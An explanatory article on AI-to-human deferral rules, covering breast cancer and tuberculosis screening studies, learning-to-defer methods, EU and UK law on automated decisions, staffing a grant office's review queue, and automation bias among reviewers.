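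The team also tested a different model on 7,074 examinations from New York, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and more than halved the number of examinations they had to read. A sensitivity of 96.7% is consistent with finding 29 of 30 cancers, in which case one more miss would have lowered it by over three percentage points. The gain in specificity is much more reliable because it was measured on thousands of healthy women.

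CoDoC also deferred more cases among women over 70, for whom the UK model raised too many false alarms, although it never saw anyone's age. This recovered much of the lost specificity but didn't bring it above the human reader's. A rule based on the score can help a group like this only if the group's scores differ from other women's. If two women have the same score, CoDoC treats them alike, even if a radiologist would be much better at reading one of the images.

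All these results combine old model scores with old clinical decisions. They assume that a radiologist would give the same answer after a deferral as in ordinary practice. The next section examines that assumption.

### Tuberculosis tests in Dhaka

The tuberculosis results include two models that deferral couldn't improve. At three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, 23,954 people had a chest X-ray and a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Radiologists and five commercial models each judged from the X-rays who needed the laboratory test. The researchers fitted CoDoC on data from half of the people and tested it on data from the other half. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

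| Model | Sensitivity alone | Specificity alone | Sensitivity with CoDoC | Specificity with CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 65.6% | 90.5% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 62.5% | 89.3% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 62.7% | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 67.9% | 90.6% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 69.1% | 91.8% | 71.7% |

For the first three models, specificity rose significantly with little loss of sensitivity, and a radiologist had to read between a quarter and a third of the X-rays. Models 4 and 5 also gained specificity but lost a point or more of sensitivity, and the paper doesn't count this as an improvement. Moving the model's own decision boundary also trades sensitivity for specificity, and it doesn't require a radiologist.

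To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC defer on up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it directly on the test data. Even with these unfair advantages, it barely improved on models 4 and 5. The radiologists performed worse than these models overall, and consulting them was worthwhile in almost no range of scores.

A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before hiring anyone to review deferred ones. If a rule can't beat the model even on the data it was fitted to, no rule that uses only the score will beat the model on new patients.

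### Automating the confident results

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, base deferral on the model's confidence, using two thresholds. The model marks an examination as normal if its score is below the lower threshold and as suspicious if it is above the upper one. A radiologist decides everything in between. In the main configuration, they set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers in the validation data scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of normal examinations scored below it.

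The radiologists' accuracy still influences the thresholds, because the researchers chose among configurations by the combined result of the model and the radiologists on validation data, much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics did. They then tested the chosen thresholds on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data, and weighted the results to match the real share of cancers.

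| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Marked normal by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Both, thresholds at 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, thresholds at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, thresholds at 99% and 97% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The model was worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the combination in the third row was better than the radiologist on both. A model can therefore be worth using for part of the work even if it isn't good enough to do all of it. The last two rows show combinations suited to different tolerances for risk. One automates more of the normal examinations but finds slightly fewer cancers than the radiologist, and the other finds more cancers but produces more false alarms and requires more reading.

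The test included only cancers that two readers together had found at screening, so each sensitivity is a share of those cancers. The sensitivities can't be compared with the UK figures, which include cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the model.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites that used a later version of the software. Radiologists saw a warning when they had cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

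Radiologists still read the examinations that the software had marked normal, so this was not deferral. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among those examinations, about 1% of the cancers detected in that group. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read those examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower.

These comparisons are less reliable than a randomised trial's because radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination. The adjusted detection rates were 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without, but the raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the difference comes from the statistical adjustment. Adjusting was reasonable because the AI group contained more examinations that the software had marked normal, but the result depends on the adjustment being correct.

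### A Swedish trial that orders by risk

The strongest evidence on dividing up mammograms comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Because the trial divided mammograms by risk, it didn't test deferral by uncertainty.

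This approach assigns the extra reader by risk, to the women with the highest predicted probability of cancer, including those for whom the prediction is nearly certain. Women in the middle of the risk scale get a single reading, as do those at the bottom. The model never decides a case alone, because at least one person reads every mammogram.

This order is reasonable for a second reader, whose role is largely to catch cancers that the first reader misses. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, and if the model ranks risk well, most of the missed cancers will be among the high scores.

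*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

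| Outcome | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that the rate was at most 20% higher with AI, and it narrowly did. It didn't show that the rate was lower. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", matches the counts, which were 82 with AI and 93 without, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

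The gain in detection is clearer. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with a 44.2% reduction in reading. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that are found at screening, and most of its rise comes from the extra cancers found. Even with the standard group's 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, finding 6.4 would give a sensitivity of 78%. Sensitivity would also rise if some of the extra cancers were slow-growing ones that wouldn't have surfaced within two years.

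According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists, so the trial can't separate the effect of these marks from that of assigning readers by risk.

### Learning to defer

CoDoC is a simple form of learning to defer, a method that Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018. It fits the deferral rule to the performance of both the model and the person, and can use everything the model knows about a case, not only its score. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the aim as minimising the combined error rate:

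P(the model decides and is wrong) + P(the person decides and is wrong).

The best rule defers a case when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's top-class probability. If every deferral instead carries the same penalty, the problem becomes Chow's, and the best rule is to defer when the model's confidence falls below a single threshold.

Neither chance is known in practice, so Mozannar and Sontag train one network to choose among the ordinary classes and an extra one, "defer". On each training case, the loss rewards the network for giving a high probability to the correct class. If the expert was right on that case, the loss also rewards it for giving a high probability to "defer":

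loss = −log q(correct class) − [expert was right] × log q(defer),

where q is the network's output and the bracket is 1 or 0. With enough data and a flexible enough network, this leads to the best rule. Suppose a case is positive with probability 0.8 and the expert is right on such cases 90% of the time. The ideal outputs are 0.8/1.9 = 0.42 for positive, 0.2/1.9 = 0.11 for negative and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for "defer". The last is the highest, so the case goes to the expert. If the expert were right only 70% of the time, the positive class would win.

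The training data must contain the input, the true answer and an expert's decision for each case. An organisation that already defers by confidence has human decisions only for its uncertain cases, so it can't learn how well people would do on the rest. It could get the missing decisions by having people also decide a random sample of the cases the model kept, like the sample the Bureau of Labor Statistics holds back.

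A simpler alternative is to train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and defer when the expert's predicted probability of being right is higher than the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this also reaches the best rule under ideal conditions, but they object that the classifier doesn't adapt to the expert. Suppose the classifier can only draw a straight line between the classes, and the data contain two groups. The expert is perfect on the larger group, where no straight line works, but a line would separate the classes well in the smaller group. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and does badly on both. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one.

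The jointly trained classifier in this example is useless on most cases without its expert, so it would fail badly if no reviewers were available. Joint training also requires being able to train the model, which is why Dvijotham and colleagues designed CoDoC to use only the model's score.

Mozannar and Sontag criticise the earlier work by Madras and colleagues on related grounds, arguing that its classifier can't adapt to the expert and that its loss doesn't lead to the best rule even with unlimited data.

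### When confidence is enough

The more elaborate methods aren't always worth the trouble. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied a small model that passes cases to a larger one, but the mathematics is the same when the second decision-maker is a person. The best rule defers a case if

P(second is right) − P(first is right) > c,

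where c is the cost of consulting the second. Confidence contains only the second term. It nevertheless produces the best possible trade-off between errors and deferrals if it puts the cases in the same order as the whole difference does.

That happens when the second decision-maker is equally accurate on every case, for example always right. It also happens when people find the model's hard cases harder too, but their accuracy falls more slowly than the model's. This was true in the worked example for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so a confidence threshold was the right kind of rule there, and human accuracy mattered only for setting the threshold.

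Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which ordering cases by the model's confidence can go wrong. The first is when the reviewer is a specialist who is excellent on some kinds of case and poor on others, as with the two groups of mammograms. The second is when labels are unreliable. If nobody can do better than guess on a case, the model's confidence is rightly low, but deferring the case wastes a review. The third is when the data change, which can make the model's confidence misleading, as it was at the ten other rivers.

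They also note that simple confidence rules often perform as well as more complex ones in practice. An organisation can use a table like the Bureau's to check whether a simple rule is enough. If people's advantage over the model grows steadily as the model's confidence falls, the organisation can keep the simple rule.

### Checking whether deferral helped

To measure the value of deferral in a running system, Palomba and colleagues compare what happened to the deferred cases with what would have happened if the model had decided them. The system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to that value.

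This is easy if the organisation stores the model's answers to those cases. In the example of the 100 letters, deferral raised accuracy on the 20 deferred letters from 60% to 80%. Overall accuracy rose by only 4 points, which is the 20-point gain times the 20% deferral rate.

Palomba and colleagues applied this to hate-speech data. Accuracy was 1.9 points higher when people decided every case than when the model did. When people decided only the 10% of cases that the best system selected, accuracy on those cases rose by 29.5 points, which raised overall accuracy by about 3 points, more than having people decide everything. On a set of galaxy images, people were worse than the model, so deferral lowered accuracy unless the model kept at least 70% of the cases.

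Sometimes the model's answers to deferred cases aren't available, perhaps because its owner won't share them with an outside auditor. The organisation can then compare cases just either side of the threshold, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. With θ at 0.6, a case with a relative confidence of 0.59 goes to a person and one at 0.61 stays with the model, though the two are about equally hard. If 86% of decisions are right just below the threshold and 78% just above it, deferral raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points for cases near 0.6.

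Comparing accuracy just above and just below the threshold works only if the model's accuracy and the person's accuracy would each change smoothly across it. If reviewers also received extra information about every case below 0.6, for instance, the jump in accuracy would include the effect of that information. The result also applies only near the threshold, and deferral may help much more or less elsewhere.

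An organisation can still use that local result to decide whether to move the threshold. A positive jump means that people would also do better than the model on the next few cases, so the organisation should defer more, and a negative jump means it should defer less. In the study's artificial data, the jump was −36 points when the model kept 20% of cases and +49 when it kept 60%. The jump was indistinguishable from zero at 40% and 50%, and the system was most accurate when the model kept between 40% and 50% of cases.

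On real data, most of the jumps were too small to distinguish from chance, partly because few test cases lay near any threshold. Subgroup comparisons have the same problem. On chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found that deferral raised accuracy on deferred male patients by up to 26 points, while the gains for women were smaller and not statistically significant. Their conclusion that deferral benefits men but not women goes beyond this evidence, because a non-significant gain doesn't show that there was no gain, and they don't report a direct test of the difference between men and women.

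In breast screening, either comparison would also take years, because it requires the true outcome for each woman. The UK researchers followed women for 39 months to establish this. At the cancer rate in their data, only about 16 of 1,000 women with scores near a threshold would have cancer.

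## European law on human review, and what reviewers do with deferred cases

Under a deferral rule, a person decides some cases and the classifier decides the rest without anyone reading them. European law gives special protection to people whose cases the classifier decides, mainly access to a human reviewer. This helps only if reviewers judge cases for themselves, an assumption behind most of the breast screening results.

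Suppose a public office receives 1,000 applications a day for a heating grant. A model estimates p, here the probability that the applicant is eligible. It refuses applications with p near 0, approves those with p near 1 and passes the rest to staff.

### Decisions that nobody read

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), set out three conditions for this right to apply in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

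Refusing a grant almost certainly meets the third condition. The right belongs to each person, so having staff review 20% of applications doesn't make the decisions on the other 80% any less automated. That is an inference from the wording, since the court was not considering a deferral system.

Article 22 does not cover every automated answer. A machine-assigned injury code changes a national table but does not affect the worker's rights. A model that clears a mammogram without human review probably does affect the woman significantly, and Article 22 has stricter rules for health data. It allows decisions based on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it requires safeguards in either case.

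The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The grant office would probably need a law. According to the court, such a law must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. The office therefore also needs people to review cases where the classifier was confident, when applicants ask for it.

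The office must also be able to show that it complies. In practice, it would need to record each applicant's p, the threshold in force that day and whether a person decided the case. Applicants are entitled to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, which plausibly includes the rule that kept their case from a reviewer.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 may also cover people whose cases do reach a reviewer. *OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data, and it gave her the score but withheld the factors behind it and their weights. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

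The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the score played a "determining role" in granting credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could escape the rules, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

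By analogy, if the grant office's reviewers almost always accept the model's answer, the model may be making the decision in the deferred cases as well. DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, a legal news summary, reports that Hamburg's data protection authority drew a similar comparison between credit agencies and AI systems that prepare decisions. But part of the court's reasoning doesn't apply to the grant office, because it runs both the model and the review and so has the information that SCHUFA's clients lacked.

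Reviewers can agree with a model at a high rate without rubber-stamping its answers. The river temperature model was right on 93% of the days its learned rule deferred, so a perfect reviewer would have agreed with it on 93% of them. A better test for rubber-stamping is to hide the model's answer on some deferred cases and measure how much less often reviewers agree with it on those.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a digital rights campaign group, objected that the package would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that this change was missing from an early compromise draft by the member states. On 22 October 2026, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that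 the member states had agreed their position but the European Parliament had not. The existing Article 22 therefore still applied.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the individual decision. Its strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness and their eligibility for public benefits. Article 9 requires a risk management process that leaves only risks judged acceptable. It also requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Neither article sets numerical values for acceptable risk, the probability thresholds or accuracy.

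The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, and disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

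This doesn't require a person to decide every case, and the measures only have to match the risks and the system's autonomy. But a queue of uncertain cases isn't enough to satisfy it. If the model wrongly refuses an applicant at a p of 0.02, no reviewer will normally see the case. Someone must be able to find and reverse such decisions, for example through held-back samples like those the Bureau of Labor Statistics used.

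When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, whatever the match's confidence score. National or EU lawmakers can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A grant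 office that starts using its model in early 2027 would therefore have more than three years to comply.

### The British test of involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed its rules on automated decisions. The new Articles 22A to 22D allow more of these decisions than EU law does, as long as people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted.

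The reform also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. According to *Article 22A*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's unofficial copy of the text, anyone judging whether a decision meets this definition must consider how far profiling determined it. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, as the grant model does.

The test of meaningful human involvement brings British law closer to the reasoning in the SCHUFA case. A clerk who clicks "confirm" on a screen full of refusals is involved, but an office would struggle to call that involvement meaningful. The article sets no minimum for disagreement, time or information, so an office has to produce its own evidence that its reviews are meaningful.

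### From a policy sentence to a number of staff

Since the law sets no maximum error rate, the organisation has to choose one. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It leaves the level to each organisation because the right level depends on the use. Risk appetite has much the same meaning here, namely the amount and kind of error an organisation has decided to accept in return for a benefit.

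Suppose the head of the grant office allows at most one wrong refusal in 200 unreviewed decisions. Experts have re-examined a large sample of past applications, and their results, scaled to one day, are below. All the figures are invented.

| p | Applications | Model's answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 200 | refuse | 2 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 50 | refuse | 4 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 80 | refuse | 16 |
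| 0.30 to 0.50 | 70 | refuse | 28 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 80 | approve | 32 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 120 | approve | 24 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 90 | approve | 7 |
| 0.95 or more | 310 | approve | 5 |

A review takes 12 minutes. Reviewers can spend six hours a day on reviews, but 15% of them are away at any time, so each person employed supplies 5.1 hours a day on average. The number of staff needed is the daily hours of review divided by 5.1, rounded up.

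| Cases sent to people | Reviews a day | Wrong refusals by the model alone | Rate among unreviewed decisions | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 1 in 20 | 0 |
| p from 0.30 to 0.70 (θ = 0.4) | 150 | 22 | 1 in 39 | 6 |
| p from 0.10 to 0.90 (θ = 0.8) | 350 | 6 | 1 in 108 | 14 |
| p from 0.05 to 0.95 (θ = 0.9) | 490 | 2 | 1 in 255 | 20 |
| p from 0.10 to 0.50 | 150 | 6 | 1 in 142 | 6 |
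| p from 0.05 to 0.50 | 200 | 2 | 1 in 400 | 8 |
| All refusals | 400 | 0 | none | 16 |

With the symmetric rule, meeting the policy requires a θ of 0.9, 490 reviews a day and 20 staff. But the policy limits only wrong refusals, and reviewing approvals can't prevent any. If people review only the refusals with a p of 0.05 or more, 8 staff are enough.

The other 12 would catch wrong approvals. With 8 staff, the office pays grants to 68 ineligible people a day, while the symmetric rule would leave 5 of those errors unreviewed. The policy doesn't cover this difference, so someone has to decide whether it matters.

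The policy is also ambiguous. "Unreviewed decisions" includes approvals, so adding easy approvals lowers the rate of wrong refusals without helping anyone the model refuses. If the policy meant one wrong refusal in 200 unreviewed *refusals*, the rule with 8 staff would fail, because 2 of its 200 unreviewed refusals are wrong. None of the cutoffs in the table would meet this stricter limit, so people would have to review all 400 refusals, which takes 16 staff instead of 8.

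The right to human intervention adds to the workload. If one in ten of the 200 people refused without review each day asks for a human review, the office has 20 more reviews a day and needs a ninth member of staff. The office also needs evidence that the rate of wrong refusals holds on new applications. By the rule of thumb from the factory section, this requires about 600 unreviewed decisions with no wrong refusals, or more if there are any.

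A lender would find this exercise harder. The grant office can have experts re-examine a refusal, but nobody can observe whether a person who never received a loan would have repaid it.

### Why a deferral rate is not a risk appetite

Two rules in the table defer 15% of cases. One sends people the cases with p between 0.30 and 0.70, and the other sends those with p between 0.10 and 0.50. Both cost the same and leave 850 applications to the model, but the first leaves 22 wrong refusals a day and the second leaves 6. An office that announces "we review 15% of cases" has therefore disclosed its budget for reviews but not the errors it accepts. The steel factory's model deferred 87.8% of its images, but the reviews would have prevented only one wrong action.

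Different people should also be responsible for different numbers. The senior official accountable for the grant should set the limit on wrong refusals, because that means weighing harm to applicants against public money. The data team can then calculate the threshold, and the operations manager can work out the number of reviews and the staff needed. Someone outside both teams should measure the errors.

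If two of the eight reviewers leave, the remaining six can do about 150 reviews a day. The data team could clear the queue by raising the lower cutoff from 0.05 to 0.10, but that would increase wrong refusals from 2 to 6 a day and break the policy. It may still be the best choice until the office can hire, but only the official who set the limit should make it.

The same problem arises when an office buys its model. Under Article 14, the provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies them for the buyer to carry out. A default threshold in the software may be a sensible starting point, but the provider can't know how much a wrong refusal harms the buyer's applicants.

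### An experiment on what reviewers see

The staffing calculation counts reviews without accounting for their quality. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether people's accuracy on deferred cases depends on what the system shows them. Much of the team worked at DeepMind, and three members also worked on CoDoC.

The task was to decide whether a photograph taken by a motion-triggered camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. About seven in ten of these photographs are empty because wind or heat set off the camera. The animals in the others may be distant, camouflaged or partly out of view. The researchers chose the range of model scores to defer by comparing the model, which was 97.2% accurate, with past volunteers, who were individually 96.1% accurate. They settled on a deferral rate of 1%. For a project that collects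 about 100,000 images a month, they estimated this would mean about 1,000 reviews and at most three hours of work.

They then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred images. Participants either saw the model's prediction or didn't, and either saw that the model had deferred or didn't, with 20 images for each of the four combinations. The researchers chose images so that the model was right on exactly half, and didn't tell participants that it had deferred all of them. The last two figures below are calculated from the averages in the paper.

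| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither message | 58.4% |
| That the model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 57% |
| Both messages | about 59% |

When participants saw no prediction, knowing that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues think people inferred that the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure effort or time. This benefit might fade in a real review team if every case in the queue is deferred, because reviewers would learn nothing new from the label.

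Seeing the prediction lowered overall accuracy because it reduced accuracy on images the model got wrong by more than it raised accuracy on the others. Without either message, participants were right about half the time on images the model had misjudged. With the prediction alone, this fell by 8.7 points to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. On images the model had judged correctly, the prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points, because participants already agreed with the model on most of them.

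By these two figures, if the model is right on a share q of deferred cases, showing reviewers its prediction would change their accuracy by an average of 5.1q − 8.7(1 − q) points, which is a gain when q is above about 63%. The experiment fixed q at 50%, but many systems are well above 63%. At the river model's 93%, accuracy would rise by about 4 points if the effects were the same, though they may well differ for another task. Even then, reviewers would miss more of the model's errors, which deferral is meant to catch.

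The experiment also shows that past accuracy can be a misleading guide to accuracy on deferred cases. The volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time on a broad mix of images, but participants who received no messages were right on only 58.4% of the deferred ones. Some of that gap is due to the selection of images, and the two groups were made up of different people. Still, an office that multiplied its deferral rate by its reviewers' usual accuracy would badly overestimate how many deferred cases they decide correctly.

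Bondi and colleagues warn that their specific results may not carry over to other data or to experts. When two specialists in the Serengeti images took the same test, knowing about the deferral helped both, but the pattern across the four conditions differed slightly.

### How far reviewers follow the machine

The researchers ran the test of real review suggested above, comparing how often participants agreed with the model on each image when they could and couldn't see its prediction. Agreement was 8 points higher when they could see it. The increase was 11.6 points for low-confidence judgements and 4.5 points for high-confidence ones. Reviewers of deferred cases are likely to be unsure more often than usual, so deferral may send them the cases on which the model's prediction influences them most.

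However, people don't always follow a machine's advice. In the German breast screening study of 2025, radiologists accepted fewer than half of the software's warnings. Bondi and colleagues review earlier research, which has mixed results. Workers screening calls about child maltreatment changed their decisions in response to a risk score, but they recognised many of its mistakes. Clinicians in another experiment made less accurate diagnoses when they received wrong advice.

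The German radiologists had already cleared an examination when the warning appeared, and participants in the Oxford pilot had already given an answer when they learned that the model disagreed. Forming a judgement first may protect people from adopting the model's, although neither study compared this with showing the model's answer first. The grant office could easily take this precaution by having reviewers record a decision before they see the model's answer. The office could then check, in every case, whether the reviewer had independently agreed with the model.

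The order in which reviewers see things is a design choice, and the AI Act contains little about it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but the organisation using the system usually sets the reviewers' workload and procedures. The Serengeti experiment supports the point about design, since the same people did better or worse depending on two lines of text.

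Workload could have a similar effect. The grant office's eight reviewers have 12 minutes for each case. If applications doubled and the number of reviewers stayed the same, they would have six minutes, and accepting the model's answer would be the quickest way to clear the queue. The deferral rate and every measure of the model's performance would not change.

### Judging the whole pathway

The grant policy covers only unreviewed decisions, so the office could comply by sending more cases to people who make worse mistakes. The office sends 200 refusals to staff each day, and 48 of those applicants are eligible. If reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of the eligible applicants, they make about 5 wrong refusals a day, more than twice as many as the model makes alone. The combined rate of wrong refusals is then about 7 in 1,000, or 1 in 147. To bring that rate down to 1 in 200, reviewers could wrongly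 refuse no more than about 6% of the eligible applicants they see.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose to judge AI agents in this way, by the reliability and cost of the agent and its human reviewers together. An organisation first defines a successful result, which can include requirements such as citing the right evidence. It also sets a target reliability Y and lists the review policies it is willing to consider. The method then picks the policy π that solves

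minimise C(π), subject to R(π) ≥ Y,

where C is the cost of running the system, including human time, and R is the share of cases that end in success. The chosen policy is then frozen, and the organisation tests it on cases that played no part in the choice. If no policy reaches the target, the system isn't ready to use with any of the reviews on offer.

The average loss can be low even when a few cases are disastrous, so the method allows a second limit, on risk. This might cap the chance of a very large loss, or the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. For the grant office, wrongly refusing someone with no other heating might count as a larger loss than an ordinary wrong refusal. Together, the limits on average loss and on risk almost fully describe risk appetite, since they cover both the amount and the kind of error.

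The researchers tested 16 systems on 750 audits of hospital records. In one type of audit, the agent has to work out whether an intensive-care patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan. It gives a verdict with a stated confidence, and the policy determines whether the verdict is accepted or sent to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. An organisation that chose GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would therefore need about a third more reviews.

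Both review rates are surprisingly high for such a modest target. If clinicians were always right, sending them a random 29.6% of Sonnet 5's cases would already raise accuracy from 72.5% to about 80.6%. The rates are probably this high partly because the result must be proven statistically. The rest of the gap could come from an assumption that reviewers make errors, or from the agent's stated confidence being a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong.

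Chatrath and colleagues note that, for a simple choice between accepting and escalating, one can compare policies by replaying saved runs instead of running the agent again. This saves a great deal of money and works well for the agent's part, because its verdict is the same whichever policy follows. It is less certain to work for the clinician's part, because a saved run can't show what a tired clinician would do after reading the agent's verdict. In the Serengeti experiment, a message on the screen was enough to change people's answers. An office that uses this method should therefore have its own reviewers decide a set of deferred cases, with the screens and time limits they have at work, and put their measured accuracy into R.
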